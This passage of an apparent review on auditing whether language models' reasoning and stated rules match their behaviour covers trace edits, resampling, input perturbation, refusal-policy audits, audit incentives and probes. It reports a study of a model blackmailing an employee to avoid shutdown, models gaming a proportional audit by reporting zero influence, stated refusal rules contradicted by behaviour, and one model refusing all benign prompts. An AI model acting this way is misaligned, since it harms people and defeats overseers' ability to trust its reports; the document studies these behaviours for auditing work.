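where q is the question, a the original answer, r the original reasoning and r′ the reasoning with one step replaced and the rest regenerated. This can detect an influence too weak to change the answer. If the probability of a grade of 6 falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the model would still most likely write 6, but the score is 0.5. The auditor needs access to the model's probabilities, which many closed services don't provide.

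They then trained three models on regenerated reasoning in which the replacement had made the original answer less likely, and on correct answers to preserve accuracy. The table compares these models with versions trained only on final answers.

| Model | Benchmark | Score, answers only | Score, LIFT | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | School maths (GSM8K) | 1.16 | 1.71 | 50% | 41% |
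| Mistral-7B | Yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | 0.07 | 0.72 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | School maths | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes/no questions | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | School maths | 0.59 | 1.12 | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes/no questions | 0.03 | 0.58 | 87% | 86% |

A score of 0.07 means that replacing a step made the original answer only about 1.07 times less likely, while 0.72 means it made the answer about half as likely. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but their error ranges for Mistral-7B on school maths do not overlap. Without training on correct answers, Qwen3-8B scored 3.14 on school maths, but its accuracy fell to 39%.

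A higher score could mean that the model uses its reasoning more, or that irrelevant text disrupts its answers more easily. The second explanation is a real possibility because the training examples all contain an irrelevant step. Truncation is a partial check because it adds no text, and the truncation scores rose too, from 3.95 to 5.32 for Mistral-7B on school maths.

Swaroop and colleagues also show that the score depends heavily on whether the model regenerates the steps after the edit. On SVAMP, another set of maths problems, replacing a step in the answer-trained Mistral-7B's reasoning gave a score of 1.04 when the model regenerated the later steps, but 2.05 when the original ones stayed in place. One likely reason is that the model could correct for the replaced step only when it wrote new steps.

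### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, delete each sentence of a model's reasoning in turn and ask for the answer again. A sentence is *necessary* if deleting it changes the answer, and *sufficient* if the model gives the original answer when shown only that sentence. They also shuffle the sentences three times, asking for the answer after each shuffle. Testing reasoning with n sentences therefore takes 2n + 3 calls to the model, and a full test of one model on one task costs about one or two dollars.

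They tested ten large models on up to four tasks. The table covers the six models with results on at least three tasks and gives the percentage of sentences that were necessary.

| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | School maths | News topics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
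| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 1.4 | 38.6 | – |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 28.4 | 76.2 | – |

Six small models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) averaged 55% on maths but only 8% on sentiment. Some answers had no reasoning to test. GPT-OSS-120B wrote two or more steps on 38% of the medical questions and usually gave just a letter.

A model that relies completely on its written steps can still give the same answer after one of them is deleted. In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. Claude wrote two steps: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × $2 = $18. If the first step is deleted, the text still contains $18. If the second is deleted, the model can still multiply the 9 by the price given in the question. Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that most of the large models' reasoning is decorative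 is therefore too strong.

Basu and Chakraborty consider the objection that the reasoning may be redundant, and reply that single sentences were usually enough, which suggests the models were not combining information across steps. But "16 eggs a day" does not determine an answer of $18, so a model that gets $18 from that sentence must be solving the problem again from the question. This shows that the model can answer without the steps, but it may still have used them the first time. Garcia recommends asking each question with no reasoning, which would show how often the model can answer without the steps. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their estimates of decorative reasoning may be upper bounds.

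The high scores are doubtful too. Deleting a sentence from MiniMax's reasoning about film reviews changed its verdict 37.1% of the time, but shuffling the sentences changed it 38.1% of the time. Their order should hardly matter, so the verdict may change after any edit, whatever content is lost. MiniMax's 76.2% on news topics comes from only 42 examples, on which it was 31% accurate, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four topics.

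### Asking for two answers

If an edit leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have read the text but solved the problem again instead of following it. An auditor can distinguish these cases by asking the model what answer follows from the edited reasoning and what answer it gets when it starts afresh.

Saffarini's *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, presented at ICML in 2026, used this method to audit eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. Saffarini corrupted each model's reasoning on 30 problems in each of four ways: adding an arithmetic error, reversing a piece of logic, swapping a fact and deleting a step. This gave 1,320 trials. Saffarini's companion paper, *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, describes the four types of corruption.

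The pooled faithfulness score was 56.1%. The newest large models scored 67% to 69%, older ones 50% to 59% and the smallest 35% to 42%. Differences in model generation and size largely explained the gap between the two companies. Each model's score comes from 120 trials with the same 30 problems, so the ranges are less precise than the number of trials suggests.

This trend is the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues found, but the tests measure different things. Working out what a corrupted argument implies takes skill, and newer models may be better at it. The more useful figure for an auditor is the share of trials, about a fifth, in which the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request but did not change its answer. A failure to understand the edited text cannot explain the unchanged answers in those trials.

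### Tampering and unfamiliar text

An edit can also change a model's behaviour if the model detects it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested how well GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model detect edits. They altered half of the traces and asked the models which ones. Without a warning that the reasoning might have been altered, the models did no better than chance. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. They were better at spotting irrelevant inserted sentences. When told that their reasoning contained one, they found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions, but they could almost never find a deleted or reworded step.

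Saffarini's models also rarely noticed errors, detecting the corruption in 1.5% of trials without a hint and 4.1% with one. Detection appeared to exceed 95% when the reasoning used a "Step 1, Step 2" template, because the task then became text matching. An auditor should therefore use the reasoning as the model wrote it.

A model can react to a bad sentence without reporting it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) measured expressions of doubt in the 20 sentences after an edit. Doubt rose sharply right after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Harmless edits raised it least. So even a model that doesn't suspect an auditor may reconsider a claim it would otherwise have left alone.

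Outsiders generally can't edit a closed model's reasoning, so Han and colleagues put the altered reasoning into a conversation instead. The models often treated it as something the user had said. In those cases, an unchanged answer may mean only that the model disagreed with the user.

### Placebo edits and other controls

An auditor can measure how much of an effect comes from the disturbance itself with a *placebo edit*, which changes the text but not its meaning. In the essay reasoning, "It cites two surveys in support" could become "It supports this with two surveys". If the real edit changes the grade in 30% of cases and the placebo changes it in 25%, only about 5 percentage points can be attributed to the changed meaning. The auditor should treat the text after the edit the same way each time, and also regenerate from the same point with no edit, as Cohen and Cohen did.

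A good placebo edit has to disturb the text about as much as the real edit does. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found that its supposedly harmless paraphrases changed the text much more than its inserted mistakes did. The paraphrases had a median similarity to the original reasoning of 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the language, while the reasoning with an inserted mistake scored at least 0.99. Even a bland sentence can change the answer. When Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", one small model put a minus sign in front of 58 of its 100 answers.

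*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also screens the real edits, accepting an edited step only if its length is within two tokens of the original's and the tested model does not assign it a much lower probability. The study uses paraphrases as placebo edits and deletes everything after the edited step so that later text cannot reveal the answer.

That study scores only problems that the model originally answered correctly, which it describes as standard practice. Pan and Pan show that this can inflate the result. Let A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit and C be 1 if the original answer was correct. The difference between the score on correct answers and the score on all answers is

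Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to occur together. Suppose a grader gets 80 of 100 essays right and follows the edit on 60 of those, but on only 5 of the other 20. Its score is 75% on the correct cases and 65% overall. In Pan and Pan's main test, of GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems, the difference was 7.4 points. An auditor who can compute the right answer after every edit has no reason to leave out the cases the model got wrong.

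### Resampling instead of hand-editing

An auditor can also avoid unnatural text by having the model write the alternatives itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) rerun a model many times from the same point in its reasoning and compare the continuations. For the essay, an auditor could restart the grader 100 times just before the sentence about evidence. If the grader calls the evidence good in 70 continuations and weak in 30, the auditor can compare the grades in the two groups.

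Macar and colleagues mainly studied a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop into the model's reasoning. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other traces had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. An auditor who used only the handwritten sentences would have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

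A model may repeat a point a few sentences after an auditor removes it, so Macar and colleagues keep resampling until the point no longer appears. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's *resilience*, then measure how the outcomes differ when the point is absent from the whole trace. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the decision to blackmail, so the model's stated wish to survive was a poor explanation of what it did. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

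The method needs many runs, 100 for each sentence in this study, and it can only test alternatives that the model sometimes writes. For example, if an essay plainly cites two surveys, the grader may never write that the essay has no evidence. A resampled sentence may also differ from the original in more ways than intended. When a teacher overrules a grader's comment, the teacher writes a sentence that the model would not have written, so an operator who wants to know whether such corrections work still has to test edits made by hand.

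### What a changed or unchanged answer shows

The auditor's conclusion about the essay grader depends on both the grade and what the model writes after the edit. In each case below, the auditor has changed the second sentence to say that the essay offers no support.

| Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The grade falls to 4, and a placebo edit leaves it at 6 | The statement about evidence affects the grade in the way the rubric requires |
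| The grade changes, but a placebo edit changes it about as often | The grade is unstable, and the test gives no evidence that the model uses the rubric |
| The grade stays at 6, and the old total is still in the text | Nothing yet, because the model may have copied the total |
| The grade stays at 6 after the model writes that the essay does cite surveys | The model checked the essay again, and its original sentence may or may not have mattered |
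| The grade stays at 6 although the new text accepts that there is no support | The grade does not follow from the reasoning now on record, because of a shortcut or an error in applying the rubric |

A changed answer shows that a model's reasoning can influence its answer, but not that the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the grade. A grader could respond correctly to every edit about evidence and still add a point for neat handwriting without mentioning it.

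An unchanged answer shows only that the model did not need that sentence, in that wording, to reach that answer. To conclude that the reasoning had no effect on the answer, the auditor also has to rule out copying, repetition and repair. Even then, as Lanham and colleagues point out, post-hoc reasoning can be faithful.

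## Changing the input to test the rules and factors a model declares

A trace edit can only test what is in the trace. An auditor can look for undeclared influences by changing the essay instead and comparing the grades. This works even on a closed model that returns only a grade. It can also test a model's general claims about itself.

### From a declared rule to a prediction

Suppose the essay grader, when asked how it works, writes that it never considers length. If that is true, two essays that differ only in length must get the same grade. The auditor can make such pairs by padding essays with sentences that repeat earlier points, then submit each version in a new conversation. If the model's claim were still in the conversation, the model might follow it just for the test. As with trace edits, the auditor also needs a control, so some essays should be submitted twice without changes.

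If two essays that differ only in length reliably get different grades, the claim that length never matters is false, but no number of pairs with equal grades can prove the claim true. A claim that a factor does matter is harder to refute. If the grader's declared rule deducts 2 points for missing evidence, removing the evidence should lower the grade by 2. A smaller drop counts against the claim only if the auditor removed all the evidence and changed nothing else in the essay.

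An explanation of a single answer can be tested in the same way. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a case in which Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model usually claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but it returns values from 2 to 11. The parameter names may have misled the model, in which case renaming them should prevent the mistake. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the names a and b.

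Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which an AI agent finds odd behaviours like this and runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each, at a cost of about one or two dollars. They expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. In *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, Shi, Li and colleagues ask the tested model itself to predict how it would behave if the input were changed.

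### Safety rules that models state themselves

Mittal's audit of four models' stated refusal policies works this way. For each of the 45 categories of harm, the model answered five questions, including whether the framing of a request matters and what its policy is in one sentence. A judge model then assigned each policy to one of four types:

- **Absolute:** the model refuses every request in the category. In symbols, refuse(x) for all x in C, where C is the category.
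- **Conditional:** the model refuses unless a stated condition holds, such as an educational purpose.
- **Adaptive:** the model states such conditions, and its response also depends on framing, such as whether the request is fictional.
- **Opaque:** the policy is too vague to test, or the model declined to describe it.

The main test set, SORRY-Bench, has 450 harmful prompts, ten for each category, and 9,000 reworded versions that use slang, misspellings or other languages. Mittal added 450 safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest and 1,974 benign prompts from OR-Bench that sound toxic. Testing four models on all 11,874 prompts gave 47,496 observations.

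A category's consistency score is the share of scored prompts on which the model did what its rule predicts. For example, GPT-4.1's stated rule was to refuse all requests involving threats, but it refused only 72 of 207, for a score of 0.348. Each model's overall score is the average across categories, excluding the opaque ones.

| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Consistency | Refused, original harmful prompts | Refused, reworded prompts |
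|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |

Some of the contradictions are clear. Llama said it would reproduce copyrighted work only with evidence of permission or a legitimate claim of fair use, then supplied the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song to a user who offered neither. The large drop in refusals after rewording also conflicts with the many policies under which framing should make no difference. But some of that drop may be measurement error, because the software looked for phrases such as "I cannot" and may have counted a refusal in Chinese as compliance.

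The overall scores depend more on how often a model refuses than on what rule it stated, so they are less informative than they look. All three testable types of rule predict a refusal for every harmful prompt in SORRY-Bench, and those prompts produced all 14,072 violations. A model could therefore raise its score just by refusing more. o4-mini, which had the highest score, also refused 100% of the benign prompts in OR-Bench.

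GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek and Llama also seems to come partly from the scoring. The published counts imply that Mittal scored absolute and conditional rules on about 200 prompts per category, including the reworded ones, but adaptive rules on only about ten. Models refused the original prompts far more often than the reworded ones. Of GPT-4.1's 45 rules, 32 were adaptive. On absolute rules alone, GPT-4.1 scored 0.324, compared with 0.264 for DeepSeek and 0.214 for Llama.

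### When compliance breaks a rule

Mittal's method counts compliance with a benign request as a violation of an absolute rule, on the grounds that a rule with no exceptions should cover benign requests too. This is reasonable only if the request falls under the rule. A model that claims to refuse all questions about lock-picking breaks its rule if it explains to a curious child how a lock works, but one that claims to refuse all help with killing can explain how to kill a frozen computer program without breaking its rule. Counting the latter explanation as a violation would reward models for refusing anything that sounds dangerous.

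The published results don't depend on how one settles this, because Mittal reports no violations from XSTest or OR-Bench. But three of the four models answered most of the XSTest prompts, and two of them claimed absolute refusal in more than 70% of categories. If the scoring had followed the described method, it should have found some violations on XSTest.

The same problem affects prompts that the benchmark labels harmful. In one violation, GPT-4.1 drafted a lease for a house in New Jersey, which broke its stated rule on unauthorised legal advice. In another, DeepSeek wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, although it had claimed to refuse all religious proselytising. The post shows that the model described itself wrongly, not that it did anything dangerous. In other cases the rule and the test don't match. All four models claimed to refuse every request for advice on poisoning animals,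 but Mittal's test of that claim included prompts on how to hunt tigers and fish for endangered species, which a model can answer without giving advice on poison.

Mittal's prompt may also have made the models' stated rules stricter. It demanded concrete, testable criteria and gave the model a sentence to complete, which Mittal acknowledges could push models towards absolute claims. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of stated and revealed preferences, lets models that are choosing between two actions answer that both are equal or that it depends, and reports those answers separately. An auditor who asks for a policy could offer similar options, then test only the claims the model states firmly.

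The choice of judge is a smaller concern. Mittal describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the four tested models, although it is one of them. When GPT-4o classified the same 180 policies, it agreed with DeepSeek-V3.1 on 156, and most of the disagreements were about o4-mini.

### Stated and inferred decision factors

An auditor can also start from many decisions, infer which factors drove them, and compare those factors with the ones the model names. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models pairs of options described by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. One theme used drugs rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model chose an option and named the most important attribute for its choice.

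To infer what drove the choices, Freedman and Toni used a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a choice between two options. They code the levels as −1, 0 and 1, and let d be option A's level minus option B's on a given attribute. If p is the probability that the model chooses A, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where each β is a weight estimated from the model's earlier choices. The contribution of an attribute is its weight times its difference. The inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts.

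Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1.0 for safety, and β₀ is zero. Drug A has high efficacy and low safety, drug B has medium efficacy and high safety, and they are equal on the other factors. Efficacy contributes +1.5 and safety −2.0, so the total is −0.5 and the probability of choosing A is about 38%. The regression predicts B because of safety, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

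Freedman and Toni tested four small models, each with and without extra reasoning, on three themes. A regression predicted 80.4% of choices on held-out problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weights all attributes equally. The model's stated attribute matched the attribute inferred to drive its choice only 61.0% of the time.

The comparison method exaggerates this gap. The inferred driver always favours the option the regression predicted, but the model chose the other option in 19.6% of cases. In those cases, the model would normally name an attribute that favoured its own choice, and this attribute could not match the inferred driver. If the two never matched in those cases, they matched in about 76% of the cases the regression predicted correctly.

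In many of the remaining mismatches, two attributes mattered almost equally, so naming either one was hardly a false report. For this analysis, Freedman and Toni recalculated the driver for the option the model chose. The named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

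In 314 cases where the attribute a model named differed from the one the regression inferred, Freedman and Toni removed each in turn. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. The regression was therefore the better guide to what affected the choice, though the attribute the model named often had a real effect too. The models also rarely named an irrelevant attribute. When the researchers replaced durability with packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border, the models named the replacement in at most 0.3% of cases.

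*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured each factor's effect without a regression. Eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models read a client profile with 18 fields, chose one of 13 financial advisors and named the three fields that influenced the choice most. To measure a field's *necessity*, the researchers changed it to a very different value and recorded how often the choice changed. To measure its *sufficiency*, they hid the other 17 fields and recorded how often the choice stayed the same.

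In 57.6% of responses, at least one field the model had not named scored higher on necessity than the lowest-scoring field it had named. In a second task, rating how risky a prompt is, the figure was 25.8%. But the second task gave unnamed factors fewer chances to outscore named ones. A client profile has 15 unnamed fields, while each prompt contained only three or four risks, which usually left at most one unnamed. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that models explain risk ratings better.

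With GPT-5.4, the share of advisor responses that left out a field with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The model's ranking of its three fields did not improve as steadily.

### Causal graphs as commitments

Unlike a list of important factors, a *causal graph* shows how the factors relate to one another, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) infers such a graph from a model's behaviour and judges the graph by how well it predicts, since there is no true graph to compare it with. *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?*, presented at ICML in 2026, instead asks the model for a graph and tests whether the model follows it. The paper calls this a *graph-contract audit*.

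Suppose a model that predicts loan defaults draws arrows to "default" from income and existing debt. It draws an arrow from "default" to "letter from a debt collector", and no arrow to or from the applicant's first name. The companion position paper, *Before Normative and Moral Alignment*, describes three kinds of commitment in a graph like this:

- Income and debt are permitted influences, so the prediction may change with them.
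- The first name is irrelevant, so changing it should leave the prediction the same.
- The collector's letter is late evidence. It exists only after a default, so it should not affect a prediction about whether to grant the loan.

An arrow can also imply that one factor is irrelevant once another is known. If the graph shows that postcode affects default only through income, changing the postcode but not the stated income should make no difference.

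In the audit, the model first reports a graph for the whole task, then makes predictions in fresh prompts that don't contain the graph. The auditor tests whether these predictions stay the same when an irrelevant factor changes and whether they use late evidence. In tasks on university admissions and loan defaults, the reported graphs often implied clear commitments, which the models' predictions frequently violated. Neither random variation between runs nor instability in the reported graphs fully explained the violations. Violations also persisted when the prompt reminded the model of its graph, so forgetting it can't be the whole explanation.

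High accuracy doesn't show that a model followed its declared procedure, and it can be a warning sign. A model can predict default extremely well on past records by using debt collectors' letters, but a lender will never have such a letter when deciding whether to grant a loan.

One objection is that a causal graph describes the world, while a prediction can reasonably use facts that aren't causes. For example, a postcode may reveal something about savings that the application form doesn't ask for, so a model could sincerely report that postcodes don't cause defaults and still use them as evidence. *Before Normative and Moral Alignment* replies that people should read the graph as a public contract about which inputs may influence the decision, whatever the true causes are. That is fair only if the auditor asked the model which inputs may influence the decision, not why people default.

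Treating the graph as a contract separates whether the model follows it from whether the model is right. A model can faithfully follow a biased graph, and people can then see the bias and object to it.

### Which factors to check on a small budget

Testing every factor takes many model calls. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, needed about 14,000 calls per model to test 800 questions with three perturbations of each factor. An auditor who can't run that many might test only the factors that the model declares important, but Zhang and colleagues show that this rewards a model for leaving factors out of its declaration.

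They define a factor's *influence*, Δ, as the probability that the answer changes when a randomly chosen alternative replaces that factor. The model reports a number p between 0 and 1 for each factor. The auditor makes n perturbations, and D is the share of them that change the answer. For each factor checked, the model loses (p − D)² points, which is known as the Brier score. The expected loss is

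E[(p − D)²] = (p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

The second term comes from sampling noise, and the model can't affect it. If the auditor's choice of which factors to check doesn't depend on the report, the model does best by reporting p = Δ. But if a higher report makes a check more likely, the model can avoid the noise by reporting a lower p.

Suppose two factors each have an influence of 0.5. The auditor can check only one, with three perturbations. The noise term is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083. Under *proportional auditing*, the auditor checks a factor with probability equal to its share of the total reported importance. If the model truthfully reports 0.5 for both, the auditor checks each with probability one half, and the expected loss is 2 × 0.5 × 0.083, or about 0.083. If the model reports zero for both, neither appears important, so the auditor checks neither and the loss is zero.

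If the auditor instead checks each factor with probability one half, whatever the model reports, the expected penalty for truthful reporting is still about 0.083. The expected penalty for reporting zeros is 2 × 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.083), or about 0.333, so truthful reporting is now the better choice.

A mixed rule sets aside part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report. This part, which Zhang and colleagues call the floor, guarantees every factor a minimum audit rate. The table gives the expected loss for two factors.

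| Report | Proportional auditing | With a 10% floor | With a 30% floor | Each factor checked half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (truthful) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.083 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 0.208 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.333 |

Proportional auditing doesn't penalize a model for hiding one of the two factors, because the auditor then uses the whole budget to check the other. Hiding a factor can even lead to a lower penalty than reporting truthfully. If one factor has an influence of 1 and the other 0.5, the penalty for reporting truthfully is about 0.028. The penalty for reporting 1 and 0 is zero, because the auditor checks only the first factor, and changing that factor always changes the answer, so the measurement has no sampling noise.

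Any floor makes hiding one factor in the table worse than telling the truth, but silence about both is cheaper than the truth until the floor exceeds 25%. In general, with the floor spread evenly over m factors, the truth beats complete silence when the floor is larger than

1 / (1 + B), where B = (ΣΔ)(ΣΔ²) / (m ΣΔc),

c is the noise term for each factor and Σ means the sum over all factors. In the two-factor case, B is 3. More perturbations reduce the noise, so the auditor can use a smaller floor. With nine perturbations per factor instead of three, the threshold falls to 10%.

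Zhang and colleagues recommend a 10% floor based on a simulation. They took measured influences from 4,000 model answers and computed which reports would lose the fewest points. Under proportional auditing, the best strategy reported 36.9% of factors as having zero influence when their true influence was higher. With a 10% floor, it reported about 98% of factors truthfully. The smaller floor was probably enough because many measured influences were close to 0 or 1, where there is little noise.

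Rewarding the model for reporting factors creates the opposite problem. If the auditor adds a bonus b for each reported factor that gets checked, a model that reports importance p for a factor with no influence gains b − p² per check. Any report between zero and the square root of b therefore gives a net gain. With a bonus of 0.25, claiming an importance of 0.3 for an irrelevant factor gains 0.16 per check. In the simulation, the bonus almost eliminated silence, but the best strategy then inflated the importance of 63.1% of factors.

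Zhang and colleagues suggest setting a higher floor for factors that are critical for safety or that models have tended to under-report. For the essay grader, the student's name is one such factor, because a biased grader is unlikely to report it as important.

### How models respond to the incentive

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether five Qwen and DeepSeek models would exploit these rules. Each model chose from a set of reports that included a truthful one, one with every factor set to zero and one with every factor inflated. When the prompt showed the expected reward for each option, the models nearly always chose the all-zero report under proportional auditing and the truthful one under fixed auditing. This is weak evidence of strategic behaviour, because the prompt included an instruction to pick the option with the highest number.

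When the prompt described the audit rule without the rewards, the models chose the truthful report much less often. In repeated games with a running score, proportional auditing led to more silence, most clearly in the two strongest models over 20 rounds. These models don't seem to work out the best strategy reliably by themselves. But training a model on such a score would reward silence directly, whether or not the model understood why.

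Even without an incentive to mislead, the models' reports were often inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues score reports by subtracting the mean squared error over all factors from 1, so a perfect report scores 1. The models' average score was 0.965 on school maths problems, 0.783 on questions about several passages of text, 0.709 on questions about social stereotypes and 0.458 on yes/no questions that need background knowledge. A model that always reported 0.5 would score at least 0.75, because its squared error could never exceed 0.25. The models' averages on the last two sets were below 0.75.

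Some of this error may come from the measurement. One model, asked how many copies of a Roald Dahl story had sold, replied that the text did not give the number. Removing any of the ten passages seemed to change its answer, and the paper concludes that the answer depended on all ten. But the software compared answers by their exact wording, so it would have recorded a change if the model had declined again in different words. The prompt for the altered questions also differed from the original. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, warn that implementation details like these can determine an audit's conclusion, and that readers cannot tell this from the reported numbers.

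Other errors are harder to dismiss. In one question, Helen did badly on the maths part of an interview and John did well, and the model answered that John was good at maths. The answer changed when the researchers swapped the candidates' identities, although the model had reported that identity did not matter.

### What input tests miss

When several factors would each produce the same decision, changing one at a time can make them all look irrelevant. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a denial. If an auditor lowers only the assets or removes only the home, the family is still refused because of the other factor, so both get a measured influence of zero. Under the squared-error score, a model that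 correctly reported both reasons would lose points, while one that reported neither would get a perfect score.

Under eligibility rules, a denial often has more than one reason, so removing one may not change the decision. Arunkumar V listed every possible combination of circumstances under a simplified version of the rules for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Of the 3,108 combinations that led to a denial, 2,176 had two or more separate reasons. In 95% of those, fixing any one reason would have left the applicant ineligible. These are shares of possible cases, not of real applicants, but they show that an auditor can conclude little when one change makes no difference.

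Pawar and colleagues' sufficiency test can find some of these overlapping causes, because it keeps one factor and removes the others. An auditor can also change factors in pairs. Ten factors make 45 pairs, which is manageable, but testing every combination would take 1,024 versions of each input. Numerical outputs also help. If the essay grader reported only pass or fail, with a pass mark of 4, an essay with 6 points would still pass after losing the 2 points for evidence, whereas a numerical grade would drop.

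Input changes can also alter more than the auditor intended. Deleting the paragraph of evidence makes an essay shorter and may leave a later sentence referring to a survey that is no longer there. If the grade falls, the cause could be the length or the broken reference. Karvonen and colleagues filter out both experiments that change several things at once and behaviours that vary for no clear reason, such as the name of a character in a story.

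The choice of replacement also affects the result. In Pawar and colleagues' risk-rating task, replacing the risk the model named first with something very different changed the rating 70.6% of the time. Rewording that risk while keeping it in the same category still changed the rating 31.1% of the time. The rewording works like a placebo edit, so a large part of the first figure may reflect sensitivity to wording rather than to the type of risk.

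Finally, different procedures can give the same answers. Freedman and Toni fitted two other statistical models to the same choices, and all three predicted new choices almost equally well (80.4% to 80.6%). Yet the drivers identified by any two of them differed in about 4% to 7% of cases. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) similarly argues that when language models are used to explain human decisions, predicting what people choose doesn't show why they chose it.

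An auditor can tell two decision procedures apart by finding an input on which they disagree. A grader that looks for a thesis and one that looks for the words "this essay argues" will give different marks to an essay that states its thesis in other words. But one grader might add up its marks to get a total, while another chooses the total first and then writes marks to fit. If both give every essay the same grade, an auditor can't tell them apart by changing the essay.

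## Looking inside the model: probes, steering and unlearning

A model that grades by adding up marks and one that chooses the total first may give identical grades but have different activations. If the second model gives a 6, its activations should encode that total before it writes the first mark, and an auditor with access to them can look for it.

### How probes and steering work

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers, and each outputs 2,560 numbers per token.

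To build a probe for essay grades, an auditor runs the grader on several hundred essays and saves the activations from one layer at one position, such as the last token before the first mark. The auditor then sorts these lists by whether the model went on to give a high or a low grade. The simplest probe is the difference between the two group averages:

w = μ(high) − μ(low).

The more closely a new essay's activations point in the direction w, the more strongly the probe predicts a high grade. The auditor tests the probe on essays not used to train it. A common score is the AUC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen high-graded essay above a randomly chosen low-graded one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

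A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that predicts the grade, but it doesn't show that the model has already chosen one. Good essays tend to get high grades from a model that follows the rubric, so a probe that picks up general quality will predict the grade before the model has judged any rubric item.

A model may also fail to use information that a probe can read. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* trained probes to read how many brackets were still open as Gemma-2 9B worked through bracket-matching puzzles. The probes were right 82.0% of the time, but the model solved 0.0% of the puzzles. That zero may partly reflect how the software read the model's answers.

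*Steering* tests whether a direction affects the output. The auditor adds w to the activations while the model is generating text:

x′ = x + αw,

where x is the original list of numbers and α sets the strength. If the grade rises when α is positive and falls when it is negative, the direction can influence the grade. Any large disturbance can change an answer, so the auditor also needs to add an unrelated direction of the same size and compare the results.

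### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

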